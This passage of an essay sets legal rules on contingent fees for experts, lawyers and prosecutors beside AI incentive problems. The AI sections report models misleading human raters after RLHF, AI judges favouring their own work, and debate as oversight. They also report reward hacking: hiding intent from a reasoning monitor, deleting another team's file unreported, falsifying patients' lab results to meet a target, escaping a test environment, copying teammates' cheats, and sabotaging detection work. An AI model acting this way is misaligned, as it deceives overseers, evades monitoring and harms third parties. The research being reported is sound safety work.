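Judge Dooling (1976), in *Person v. Association of Bar of City of New York*, agreed with him and called the ban "too irrational to survive Fourteenth Amendment analysis." He reasoned that any payment "for" testimony is an incentive to lie, and that the rule already dealt with this by requiring an expert's fee to be reasonable. He saw no reason to forbid a reasonable fee just because the expert would lose it if the client lost. The ban also put plaintiffs without money at a disadvantage, because they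 could hire a lawyer on contingency if the merits of the case attracted one, but could not hire an expert that way, while a rich opponent could simply pay.

He still left in place the ban on paying witnesses to give particular testimony, and he accepted that a fee set as a percentage of the recovery might be unreasonable in itself.

The Second Circuit reversed him in 1977, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. As Woodroof recounts, the appeals court held that the rule did not deny anyone a fundamental right, since Person's clients were already in court. It accepted that contingent fees would help poorer litigants in complex cases, but thought the danger of false testimony was real and that the rule's makers were entitled to give that danger more weight.

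Person had responded to the point about false testimony by arguing that cross-examination would reveal the expert's stake, that experts who work regularly for the same companies have a stake anyway, and that many experts on fixed fees go unpaid when their side loses. The court said these arguments might be reasons to change the rule, but they didn't make the rule unconstitutional.

Heedy, writing before the reversal, argued that the ban affects the quality of a case, not the right to bring one. He also objected that Dooling had accepted without supporting facts that Person kept running into the problem. Woodroof sided with Dooling, writing that he had been concerned with *genuine* access to the courts and that the appeals court never explained how clients who couldn't afford essential testimony had such access.

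The appeals court was right about the incentive but said little about how it works. Suppose an economist could raise his client's chance of winning from 40% to 60% by shading his testimony. With a flat fee of $10,000, he earns the same whether or not he does. If he is paid only after a win, and wins are about as common as losses, he will need a fee of about $20,000 to make the risk worthwhile. Shading his testimony then raises his expected pay by about $4,000. A fee that depends on the verdict creates this incentive even if its size is reasonable.

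Dooling was right that the ban hurts poor litigants, but there is a less dangerous way to pay experts. DR 7-109(C) itself let a lawyer advance or guarantee an expert's fee. Injury lawyers do this when they lend clients the costs of a case, and the expert's fee doesn't depend on the verdict. This didn't help Person, who would have had to finance a suit against General Motors. The ban most hurts litigants whose lawyers can't afford to lend them the money.

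The rule is also looser in practice. In *Seigel v. Merrick* (1980), a shareholder with less than $1,000 of stock had an expert whose fee came to $12,225. The defendants argued, plausibly, that the expert would not have tried to collect the full fee if the shareholder had lost. The Second Circuit found no violation, because an expert may choose not to collect a fee he is owed. But if everyone knows he won't collect the full fee after a loss, his pay effectively depends on the outcome.

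### Bias among experts with no stake in the verdict

An experiment later supported Dooling's suspicion that every payment affects testimony. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard risk measures. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with differences of up to d = 0.85.

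The statistic d is the gap between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time. Without bias, the figure would be 50%. This was the largest gap. The gaps were wider on the Psychopathy Checklist, where the scorer judges traits such as callousness, than on the Static-99R, which is based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

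No expert in the experiment stood to earn more from a conviction or an acquittal. The researchers assigned the sides, so lawyers couldn't have picked experts who already agreed with them. The experts could still be influenced by knowing who had hired them, and perhaps by hoping to be hired again, and a ban on contingent fees doesn't remove either influence.

That doesn't make the ban useless. The experiment by Murrie and colleagues included no experts with contingent fees, so it can't tell us how much more biased such experts would be. But it shows that a flat fee is a poor guarantee of neutrality, and that a judge who asks only whether the fee is contingent will miss a good deal of bias.

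Shaper reached a similar view in 1977 without data. He defended the ban, mostly because contingent fees make testimony look bought whether or not it is, but he thought the deeper problem was that experts work for a party at all. He wanted courts to appoint impartial experts, which resembles the later idea of paying auditors from a central pool. A court's expert has no side to please, but if the expert belongs to one school of a divided profession, the parties may have a harder time exposing that allegiance.

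### Crime laboratories that collect a fee on conviction

Private litigants can't offer an expert a fee for a favorable verdict, but some states have provided one to crime laboratories by statute. *The Criminal Justice System Creates Incentives for False Convictions* (Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks, 2013) describes laws that fund these laboratories partly through charges on convicted defendants. In North Carolina, for example, a judge orders a convicted defendant to pay $600 toward the state laboratory if it tested evidence in the case. The laboratory gets no such fee if the test clears the suspect or the jury acquits.

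If a laboratory's work contributes to 3,000 convictions a year and each carries a $600 fee, defendants owe $1.8 million a year, although many will never pay. Opinion 553 disqualified the Texas tax company's appraiser because his employer had a stake, even though he could have been on a salary himself. The same reasoning would bar the laboratory's analysts from testifying in any case that carries the fee, even though they earn salaries and may never think about it.

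The legal difference is that the legislature requires this payment, so it is not an inducement prohibited by law under Rule 3.4(b). Its legality does not make the evidence more reliable, and a jury is less likely to hear about a court charge than about a private expert's contract.

Koppl and Sacks showed that the incentive exists but did not measure its effect on test results. A laboratory that reported false matches would also risk scandal and losing its accreditation. The effect is most likely where the analyst has to use judgment, such as with a smudged fingerprint or a mixture of several people's DNA, and where nobody will repeat the test. The fee is easy to remove, because the state could collect the same money from defendants and give the laboratory a fixed budget.

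### Models that learn to convince the people who score them

Like a juror listening to an expert witness, someone who asks an AI model about a drug interaction or a clause in a lease usually can't check the answer. They rely on it because they think the model is likely to be right. Developers have often trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. When the raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, RLHF rewards the model for convincing them, just as a fee that depends on the verdict rewards an expert witness for convincing the jury.

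We can apply the arithmetic of the weld example to a model without deciding whether it has private beliefs. We only need to know how often its wrong answers look right. If training doubles that rate without adding correct answers, a convincing answer becomes weaker evidence that the model is right.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models in the usual way to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programs. On the reading questions, the trained models invented or selected supporting evidence.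 On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tried.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code behind these results in 2025 and found errors that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the errors in one of the experiments, they didn't find the effect. The original study still shows what can happen when a score is badly matched to correctness, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

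*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, describes a much larger study that deliberately rewarded persuasion. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with various models. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate, even though inaccuracy was not rewarded. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

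If people can check a claim, being right may be the easiest way to convince them. The danger of a persuasive but wrong answer grows as the rater can verify less of what the model asserts. For the same reason, courts worry more about a doctor's estimate of future pain than about his reading of an X-ray.

### AI judges with a side

Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI models, partly because models are cheaper and read faster. An AI judge isn't paid a fee, but it may still favor a side, as the experts in the forensic experiment did. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, 2024) found that models gave their own summaries higher scores than human readers thought they deserved. Models that were better at recognizing their own writing also favored it more.

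Later models have the same problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave recent models tasks from its own research and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of its staff. The models preferred their own output to better human work.

If a developer uses such a judge to score answers during training, the model will learn to write answers that the judge scores highly. Repeated rounds can then raise scores without improving the work. Hiding who wrote an answer, a natural remedy for human allegiance, may not help if the judge can recognize the style. Using a judge from a different model family removes the simplest form of the bias, but models from different companies may share many of the same tendencies.

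### Debate: two rewarded advocates and a neutral judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes replacing the single expert with two copies of a model that argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. Training rewards whichever copy the judge believes. As in a courtroom, only the advocates are rewarded by outcome. The judge gains nothing from either answer, and the design would fail if the judge were rewarded more for one of them.

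The hope is that a judge can settle a dispute too large to examine in full. Suppose one debater says that 1,024 entries in a ledger add up to $5 million, and the other says they don't. The first debater must state the total for each half of the entries, and the second picks the half whose total it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds they are arguing about one entry, which the judge can look up. If the first debater lied about the original total, it must also lie about a smaller part, and an able opponent will keep picking the part with the false total until only a false entry is left for the judge to check.

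In complexity theory, a judge who can check only short calculations could use perfect debaters to answer any question in the class PSPACE. With a single adviser who offers one proof, the same judge could answer only questions in NP, which most researchers think is a much smaller class. These results assume perfect play, which real debaters don't achieve.

In the first large experiments, debate made judges more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges got 88% right after a debate and 60% unaided, while AI judges got 76% and 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) trained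 models to win debates. An AI judge became more accurate when it heard the trained debaters, but training a single adviser to persuade the judge, with no opponent, didn't improve its accuracy. Both kinds of training rewarded persuasion, so this is good evidence that the opponent matters.

Debates also helped people judge claims on subjects they had strong views about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after a conversation with one AI adviser. The gain was larger for people who began with mainstream views than for skeptics.

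Other results are less favorable. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks with AI judges in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat a single adviser throughout, but compared with letting the judge answer alone, it clearly helped only where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Results on mathematics, logic and similar questions were mixed. In the story experiments, the honest debater could often win by quoting the right line, but many questions that people take to experts can't be settled by a quotation.

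A judge may also fail when the model it oversees is much more capable. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how oversight in four games changed as the overseen model grew stronger. When the model was 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to take about 91% of the points, the paper estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. Even debate would fail nearly half the time, which makes it a weak safeguard.

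Debate also has a theoretical weakness, because a dishonest debater can build an argument of hundreds of plausible steps with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to the error, so the dispute can't be traced to a single entry. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed a form of debate in which the second debater assigns probabilities to the first one's claims without having to name the false one. Their guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

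Trials have the same weakness when both sides bring experts whom the jury can't follow. Courts have responded by having the judge examine the expert's methods before the jury hears the opinion.

### Machine output as evidence

Federal courts may soon apply their test for expert testimony directly to AI. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits an expert's opinion only if it is more likely than not that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and that the expert reliably applied reliable methods. A party who offers software output without an expert to explain it can argue that the rule doesn't apply, since it concerns witnesses. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same standard, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

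The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 16, 2026. A new rule of evidence also needs the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it, so Rule 707 can't take effect before December 2027.

The draft has no counterpart to the ban on contingent fees. It doesn't address whether the software's vendor earns more from one verdict than another, or whether the model's training rewarded convincing reports rather than correct ones. An opponent could raise the training when disputing the reliability of the software's methods, but only if the vendor discloses it.

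## Payment by results as a temptation to cheat

An expert witness can slant an opinion without noticing, but the oldest objection to payment by results is that someone who earns nothing unless he wins will deliberately bribe, threaten or lie to win. American courts were raising this objection against lobbyists and people who sold their influence over pardons more than a century before Thelma Simon's case.

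### Contracts with a "corrupting tendency"

In the 1890s an Ohio law firm, Shay & Cogan, agreed to defend a man named Anderson against several indictments and to keep a grand jury from indicting another man, Weber. The firm later sued Weber for its fee. The trial judge let the jurors consider whether the lawyers had acted in good faith, and they found for the firm. In *Weber v. Shay & Cogan* (1897), the Ohio Supreme Court reversed the judgment and held the contract void because its purpose was to influence a grand jury, which meets in secret. It did not matter whether the lawyers had done anything corrupt, or that they believed Weber was innocent. The court took its test from an 1865 US Supreme Court decision, which was based on the "corrupting tendency" of agreements to pay someone for obtaining a government contract. Arkansas courts relied on the same phrase when they refused to enforce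 a contract to obtain testimony for a fee that depended on the result.

In *Peyton v. Margiotti* (1959), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered a contingent fee paid when hardly any legal work was left to do. Charles Peyton was serving 10 to 20 years for murder. His lawyer, Charles Margiotti, had already persuaded the Pardon Board to release him, and only the governor's signature was missing. In September 1954 Peyton's family brought Margiotti $5,000 in cash, which he agreed to return if Peyton was not free by Christmas. The governor didn't sign in time, and Margiotti kept the money. The court did not accuse him of bribing anyone, but it held the agreement void, saying that the rule on contingent fees is stricter in criminal cases "because of the danger of corrupting justice." The family still got the $5,000 back with interest, because the court thought a client less at fault than his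 lawyer.

The ABA gave the same reason in its criminal justice standards. In the 1980 edition's commentary, which Lushing quotes, it warned that a contingent fee may tempt a defense lawyer into "improper or corrupt tactics to enhance the fee."

Lushing thinks the old cases are poor authority for this, because they condemned the service, not how it was paid for. Weber's contract had no contingent fee. In *Ormerod v. Dearman*, an 1882 Pennsylvania case, a lawyer was to get $2,000 if he persuaded a husband to drop a prosecution for fornication, but the court objected to any contract for stifling a prosecution. The opinion cites an earlier contract for getting a man out of the draft, which was void whether the pay was fixed or contingent. Lushing reads *Peyton* the same way, since it relied on a precedent against buying pardons by any means.

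He is right about *Weber* but less convincing about *Peyton*. The Pennsylvania court quoted a rule that lets a lawyer contract to prepare a pardon petition and argue for it. It then objected that Margiotti's agreement went beyond this and was "wholly contingent" on success. The form of payment therefore did matter, because a flat fee for the same argument would have been lawful.

### When cheating pays

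For a lawyer who cares only about money, cheating pays when

F × g > d × L

Here F is the fee for winning, g is how much cheating raises the chance of winning, d is the chance of detection, and L is what detection would cost the lawyer. Suppose the fee is $60,000, cheating adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning, the chance of detection is 5%, and the penalty is $100,000. Cheating then brings in $12,000 and costs $5,000 on average. If the client has paid a flat fee in advance, cheating brings in nothing extra but still costs the lawyer $5,000 on average.

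The state could allow the fee and try to deter cheating directly. In this example, it would have to raise the chance of detection to 12% or the penalty to $240,000. But if only 1% of cheats were caught, the penalty would have to reach $1.2 million, more than many lawyers could pay. That is the best argument for banning the fee itself where misconduct is hard to detect, as it was before Weber's secret grand jury.

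A fee agreement is easier to expose than a private attempt to influence a juror, because one party to the agreement may have a reason to disclose it. Weber, for example, avoided paying his bill by having his own contract declared illegal. But a client who wins and is happy to pay will keep quiet, and cheating is most likely to have worked in those cases.

Lushing's point that lawyers want to win under any fee applies here too, since a well-known acquittal brings in clients. If an acquittal is worth $30,000 in new business, the flat-fee lawyer in the example expects to gain $6,000 by cheating, which is more than the $5,000 it costs him. With the contingent fee he would expect to gain $18,000. The ban therefore removes two-thirds of the expected gain, but this lawyer still cheats. It would stop him only if an acquittal brought in less than $25,000 in new business.

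Others have argued that the fee doesn't affect anyone's honesty. In the ABA's 1908 debate, a delegate said of civil claims that the accusation that contingent fees lead to more perjury "rests solely in assertion," and asked why a fee would sway an otherwise upright lawyer. The American Trial Lawyers' Association allowed contingent fees in criminal cases in its own code, which no state adopted, and argued that an unscrupulous lawyer would fabricate a defense whatever the fee arrangement.

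Both arguments divide lawyers into the honest and the corrupt. But cheating in the example yields an average profit of $7,000, so it would tempt any lawyer who would give up less than $7,000 to keep a clear conscience. Many of them would never cheat on a flat fee. The delegate's complaint about evidence is still valid, because nobody has measured how many such lawyers there are.

The temptation is probably greatest where the conduct isn't clearly forbidden. *Gambling With Ethics and Constitutional Rights* (2003) describes a hypothetical defense lawyer with evidence that he does not know to be false but that a reasonable person would not believe. He is unlikely to face any penalty for offering it, so the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero and even a small gain is enough to tempt him.

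None of this explains why the law treats criminal defense differently from injury claims. An injury lawyer who takes a third of a $180,000 verdict also gets $60,000. Lushing adds that civil lawyers can invent or inflate a claim, which a defense lawyer can't do, and that the police and prosecutors watch a defense lawyer's work closely. The ABA answers that the stakes are higher in criminal cases. That is true of many of them, but it doesn't show that defense lawyers cheat more.

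The argument is stronger where an official has wide discretion and decides in private, and pardons are the clearest example. Barr (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Fees in Presidential Pardons*, reports that some white-collar offenders were said to be ready to spend $1 million or more seeking clemency. He argues for allowing contingent fees, since most applicants have already been sentenced and have no plea offer for the lawyer to misjudge. This is a good answer to the conflict of interest in Simon's case, but it doesn't address the worry in *Peyton*. In 2001, Hugh Rodham, Hillary Clinton's brother, returned a success fee of about $200,000 for obtaining a pardon. Barr recalls that the press was interested in Rodham's access to the White House, not in how the client had paid.

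Barr writes that no decision directly addresses the question, although *Peyton* comes close. Ethics committees have split on other work after conviction. Florida's committee rejected a fee that the lawyer would refund if he failed, while the District of Columbia's committee approved a contingent fee for a petition to set aside an old court-martial. The concurring judges in *Peyton* suggested a middle course. Pennsylvania's Pardon Board already required applicants to state their lawyer's fee, contingent or not, and could refuse to hear a petition if the fee suggested that the lawyer was selling influence.

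### Reward hacking

An AI model can also win improperly, through reward hacking, which means getting a high score by means that defeat the purpose of the task. Ordinary outcome reward does little to discourage this, because under binary grading a cheat that the checker catches scores the same as an honest failure. The penalty in the inequality is therefore zero, and training favors any cheat that makes a pass more likely. Suppose a cheat adds 20 percentage points to the chance of passing and the checker catches 5% of cheats. To make cheating unprofitable, the developer would have to deduct more than four times the reward for success for each cheat caught.

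Penalizing cheating can also train a model to hide it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdict became part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

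Several groups have measured how often finished models cheat. The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

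OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less variation between models on harder tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) describes tests in which a model must break into a simulated computer system while staying within set rules. All five models tried to break the rules in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its monitor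 may have missed some attempts.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concluded that a developer's training methods matter a good deal. When asked afterward, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Cheating on a test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. That same month, a group of OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA describes the break-in as a prominent case of reward hacking.

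### Agents with a target to meet

Businesses often give the agents they deploy a numerical target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when an agent can't reach its target honestly. Each of its 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in medicine, sets a target that conflicts with rules the agent must respect. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' lab results as data-entry errors, without any evidence, and changed them.

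Each scenario had two versions. In the first, the agent was told to make sure it reached the target, and in the second, it was told only how much depended on reaching it. For some of the twelve models, the table gives the share of runs in which the model deliberately broke the rules.

| Model | Told to reach the target | Told only what depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
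| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% |

Some models behaved worse when given a direct order, but several behaved as badly or worse without one. An owner who only mentions that a bonus or a deadline depends on a figure may get the same falsified records as one who demands that figure.

When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own 17 violations to judge, it classified 14 as unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain much of this behavior. The setting also made a large difference. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing results for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when doing nearly the same work for a grant renewal. Newer models weren't reliably safer. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 6.3% with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% with GPT-5.5.

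The models received these targets at run time, so the benchmark measures habits each model had already acquired in training and can't show which part of training produced them. It also relies on invented scenarios and on AI judges, whose verdicts no person checked.

### What the low rates show

The best results show that a capable agent need not cheat often. Leading developers all train their models heavily with reinforcement learning, yet the models' cheating rates on the same tests differ by a factor of more than seventy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 0.8%, which would be hard to explain if rewarding outcomes inevitably led to cheating.

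A low cheating rate on one test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs under performance targets, but it tried to cheat in 9.1% of AISI's security tests. GPT-5.5 broke rules much more often than Opus 4.7 under performance targets, yet in another study cited by Vaid, Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

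The number of runs matters too. If a model's true rate of breaking the rules in scenarios like those of Li and colleagues were 8.8%, it would still have a 2.5% chance of getting through all 40 without a violation. This is why they give 8.81%, not zero, as the upper bound for Opus 4.7. An agent also does far more work than a lawyer. If a company gives an agent 100 tasks a day, each with a 0.8% chance of cheating, there is a 55% chance that the agent will cheat at least once on any given day.

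### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents often work in teams and read each other's output, so one agent's success can influence the rest. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming task with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade working around the tests but let the agent stop and explain the problem instead.

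Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, but 44% (30 of 68) cheated when Vaid told them in one sentence that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents in teams that had no such sentence and no earlier work to look at, 6% (4 of 68) cheated. The sentence only told the agents what would count as success. It offered no reward and did not lift the ban on cheating.

A teammate's example had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In another, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

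That is a small benefit from catching and punishing a cheat, probably because the agents could still learn from the record a method that worked, on a problem where honest work was certain to fail. Lawyers considering a bribe usually don't have a colleague's successful bribe to copy.

Timing made more difference than punishment. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

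In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

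### From cheating in training to other misconduct

In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. The agents had fixed parameters, and the influence mostly ended with the conversation, but cheating that a model learns in training stays in its parameters.

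Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied that case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model that had only learned to predict text information about ways to cheat, then trained it by rewarding outcomes on real coding tasks that Anthropic knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. InternetUA mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

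The Ohio court in *Weber* worried that a contract would lead lawyers to corrupt one grand jury. The Anthropic experiment suggests that the risk is broader, and that rewarding one kind of cheating can change conduct in unrelated work. But MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately made the cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens when a developer is trying to prevent it.

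After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. A third remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model cheated as often as before, but most of the wider misconduct never developed. The likely explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking a rule teaches it to break rules, but a model with permission isn't breaking one, so it learns only how to do that task.

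## Prosecutors, judges and claims reviewers: payment that depends on the decision

A lawyer who wants to sway a grand jury or obtain a pardon has to influence someone else's decision, but a prosecutor, judge or claims reviewer whom a government pays by results has a financial stake in a decision they make themselves. The people affected by that decision did not hire the decision-maker and can't dismiss them.

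This removes the best defense of a contingent fee, that the client chose it. An injured client can refuse to sign, and even Richard Winkler, who raised his own lawyer's bonus, could have found another lawyer. A defendant has no say in how the state pays its prosecutor, and his consent would mean little because he can't take his case elsewhere. The government consents to the fee but isn't endangered by it, and may even profit from the decisions it rewards.

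### Fees for convictions

In the New Mexico case *Baca v. Padilla* (1920), a lawyer who helped the prosecution had a contract for a reasonable fee after an acquittal and a larger one after a conviction. Lushing recounts that the court feared such a lawyer might seek a conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty. The court also saw no need for the fee, since the state can afford to prosecute. A Kentucky court had gone further in 1864, suggesting that a lawyer who helped the prosecution was doing his civic duty and hardly needed pay.

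Lushing would let defense lawyers take contingent fees but accepts this rule for prosecutors, because a prosecutor has discretion that a defense lawyer lacks. A prosecutor can decline to bring a charge, or drop one when a witness changes his story. If she earns more from convictions, each of these decisions costs her money.

The US Supreme Court considered a judge with a similar stake in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). The mayor of North College Hill, Ohio, tried Ed Tumey for possessing liquor and fined him $100. The mayor also collected $12 for himself, which he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. The Court held that this denied Tumey due process, because such a fee might lead an average person "not to hold the balance nice, clear and true" between the state and the accused.

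Tumey didn't have to show that the mayor's $12 fee had changed the verdict, but Winkler had to prove that his lawyer's bonus had harmed his defense. One of New York's reasons for requiring that proof was that the state can't guard against a private contract it doesn't know about. Ohio couldn't make that argument, because its own laws allowed the mayor's fee.

In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), another Ohio mayor kept nothing for himself, but fines from his court supplied a large part of the village's income. The Supreme Court thought this was enough of a temptation to disqualify him as a judge. The defendant could get a fresh trial before a different judge, but the Court held that he was entitled to a neutral judge the first time. Crime laboratories that collect a fee on conviction have a stake similar to the mayor's, although their analysts don't decide the verdict.

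### Private lawyers who sue for the government

Government lawyers also have power over people in civil cases. In *People ex rel. Clancy v. Superior Court* (1985), Corona, California, had hired a private lawyer, James Clancy, to bring a public nuisance suit against an adult bookstore. His rate was $60 an hour, but it fell to $30 if the city lost. The California Supreme Court disqualified him, reasoning that a government lawyer in a civil case, like a prosecutor, must "seek justice" and not merely win, and that Clancy's fee gave him a personal interest in winning.

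Many state attorneys general nevertheless hire private lawyers on contingent fees. They say they could not bring some large suits without such lawyers because they lack the staff, expertise and money, and their defenders add that most use the arrangement sparingly (Godesky 2009, *State Attorneys General and Contingency Fee Arrangements*). The best-known example is the litigation against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Under the 1998 settlement, which was worth $246 billion, private lawyers received $14 billion in fees. This was equivalent to less than 6% of the settlement, far below the third that injury lawyers usually charge.

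Some states managed without contingency-fee lawyers. Virginia's attorney general pursued the tobacco companies with his own staff, and New York's Eliot Spitzer, known for aggressive suits, refused on principle to hire lawyers on contingency. Virginia is weak evidence that the private lawyers were unnecessary, though, because the companies settled with most of the states together, and the other states' suits added to the pressure to settle.

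Oklahoma's 2005 suit against poultry companies shows what can go wrong when a state hires lawyers on contingency. The state accused the companies of polluting rivers with chicken waste, and its contract gave three outside law firms between a third and half of any damages. The companies objected that this rewarded the firms for pursuing money at the expense of other remedies. A $30 million payment would earn the firms at least $10 million, while an order to stop the pollution would earn them nothing more. Critics also complain that attorneys general give these contracts to political allies, and that the suits let a state raise money and regulate an industry without going through the legislature. In 2007, President George W. Bush barred federal agencies from hiring lawyers on contingency.

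California relaxed its own rule in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), in which cities and counties were suing the former makers of lead paint. The state's Supreme Court thought *Clancy* had gone too far in forbidding contingent fees in every public nuisance suit. Clancy's suit threatened to close a business and restrict what it could sell, while the paint companies had stopped selling lead paint long before and mainly stood to lose money. The court allowed the fees on these conditions:

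- The government's own lawyers keep complete control of the case and can veto any decision by the outside lawyers.
- A government lawyer with supervisory authority is personally involved.
- Only the government's lawyers decide whether to settle.
- The defendants may contact those lawyers directly, without going through the outside firm.

These conditions return the power over the defendant to supervisors who have no stake in the result. Whether the conditions work depends on how closely the supervisors follow the case. Godesky had warned a year earlier that courts often seemed satisfied with contract language and assurances of control. An office that hires outside lawyers because it lacks staff and expertise may also struggle to tell when their advice is self-interested.

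### How Medicare pays companies to review treatments

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. On January 1, 2026, it began paying private technology companies for refusing requests for treatment. The pilot program, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031. It covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

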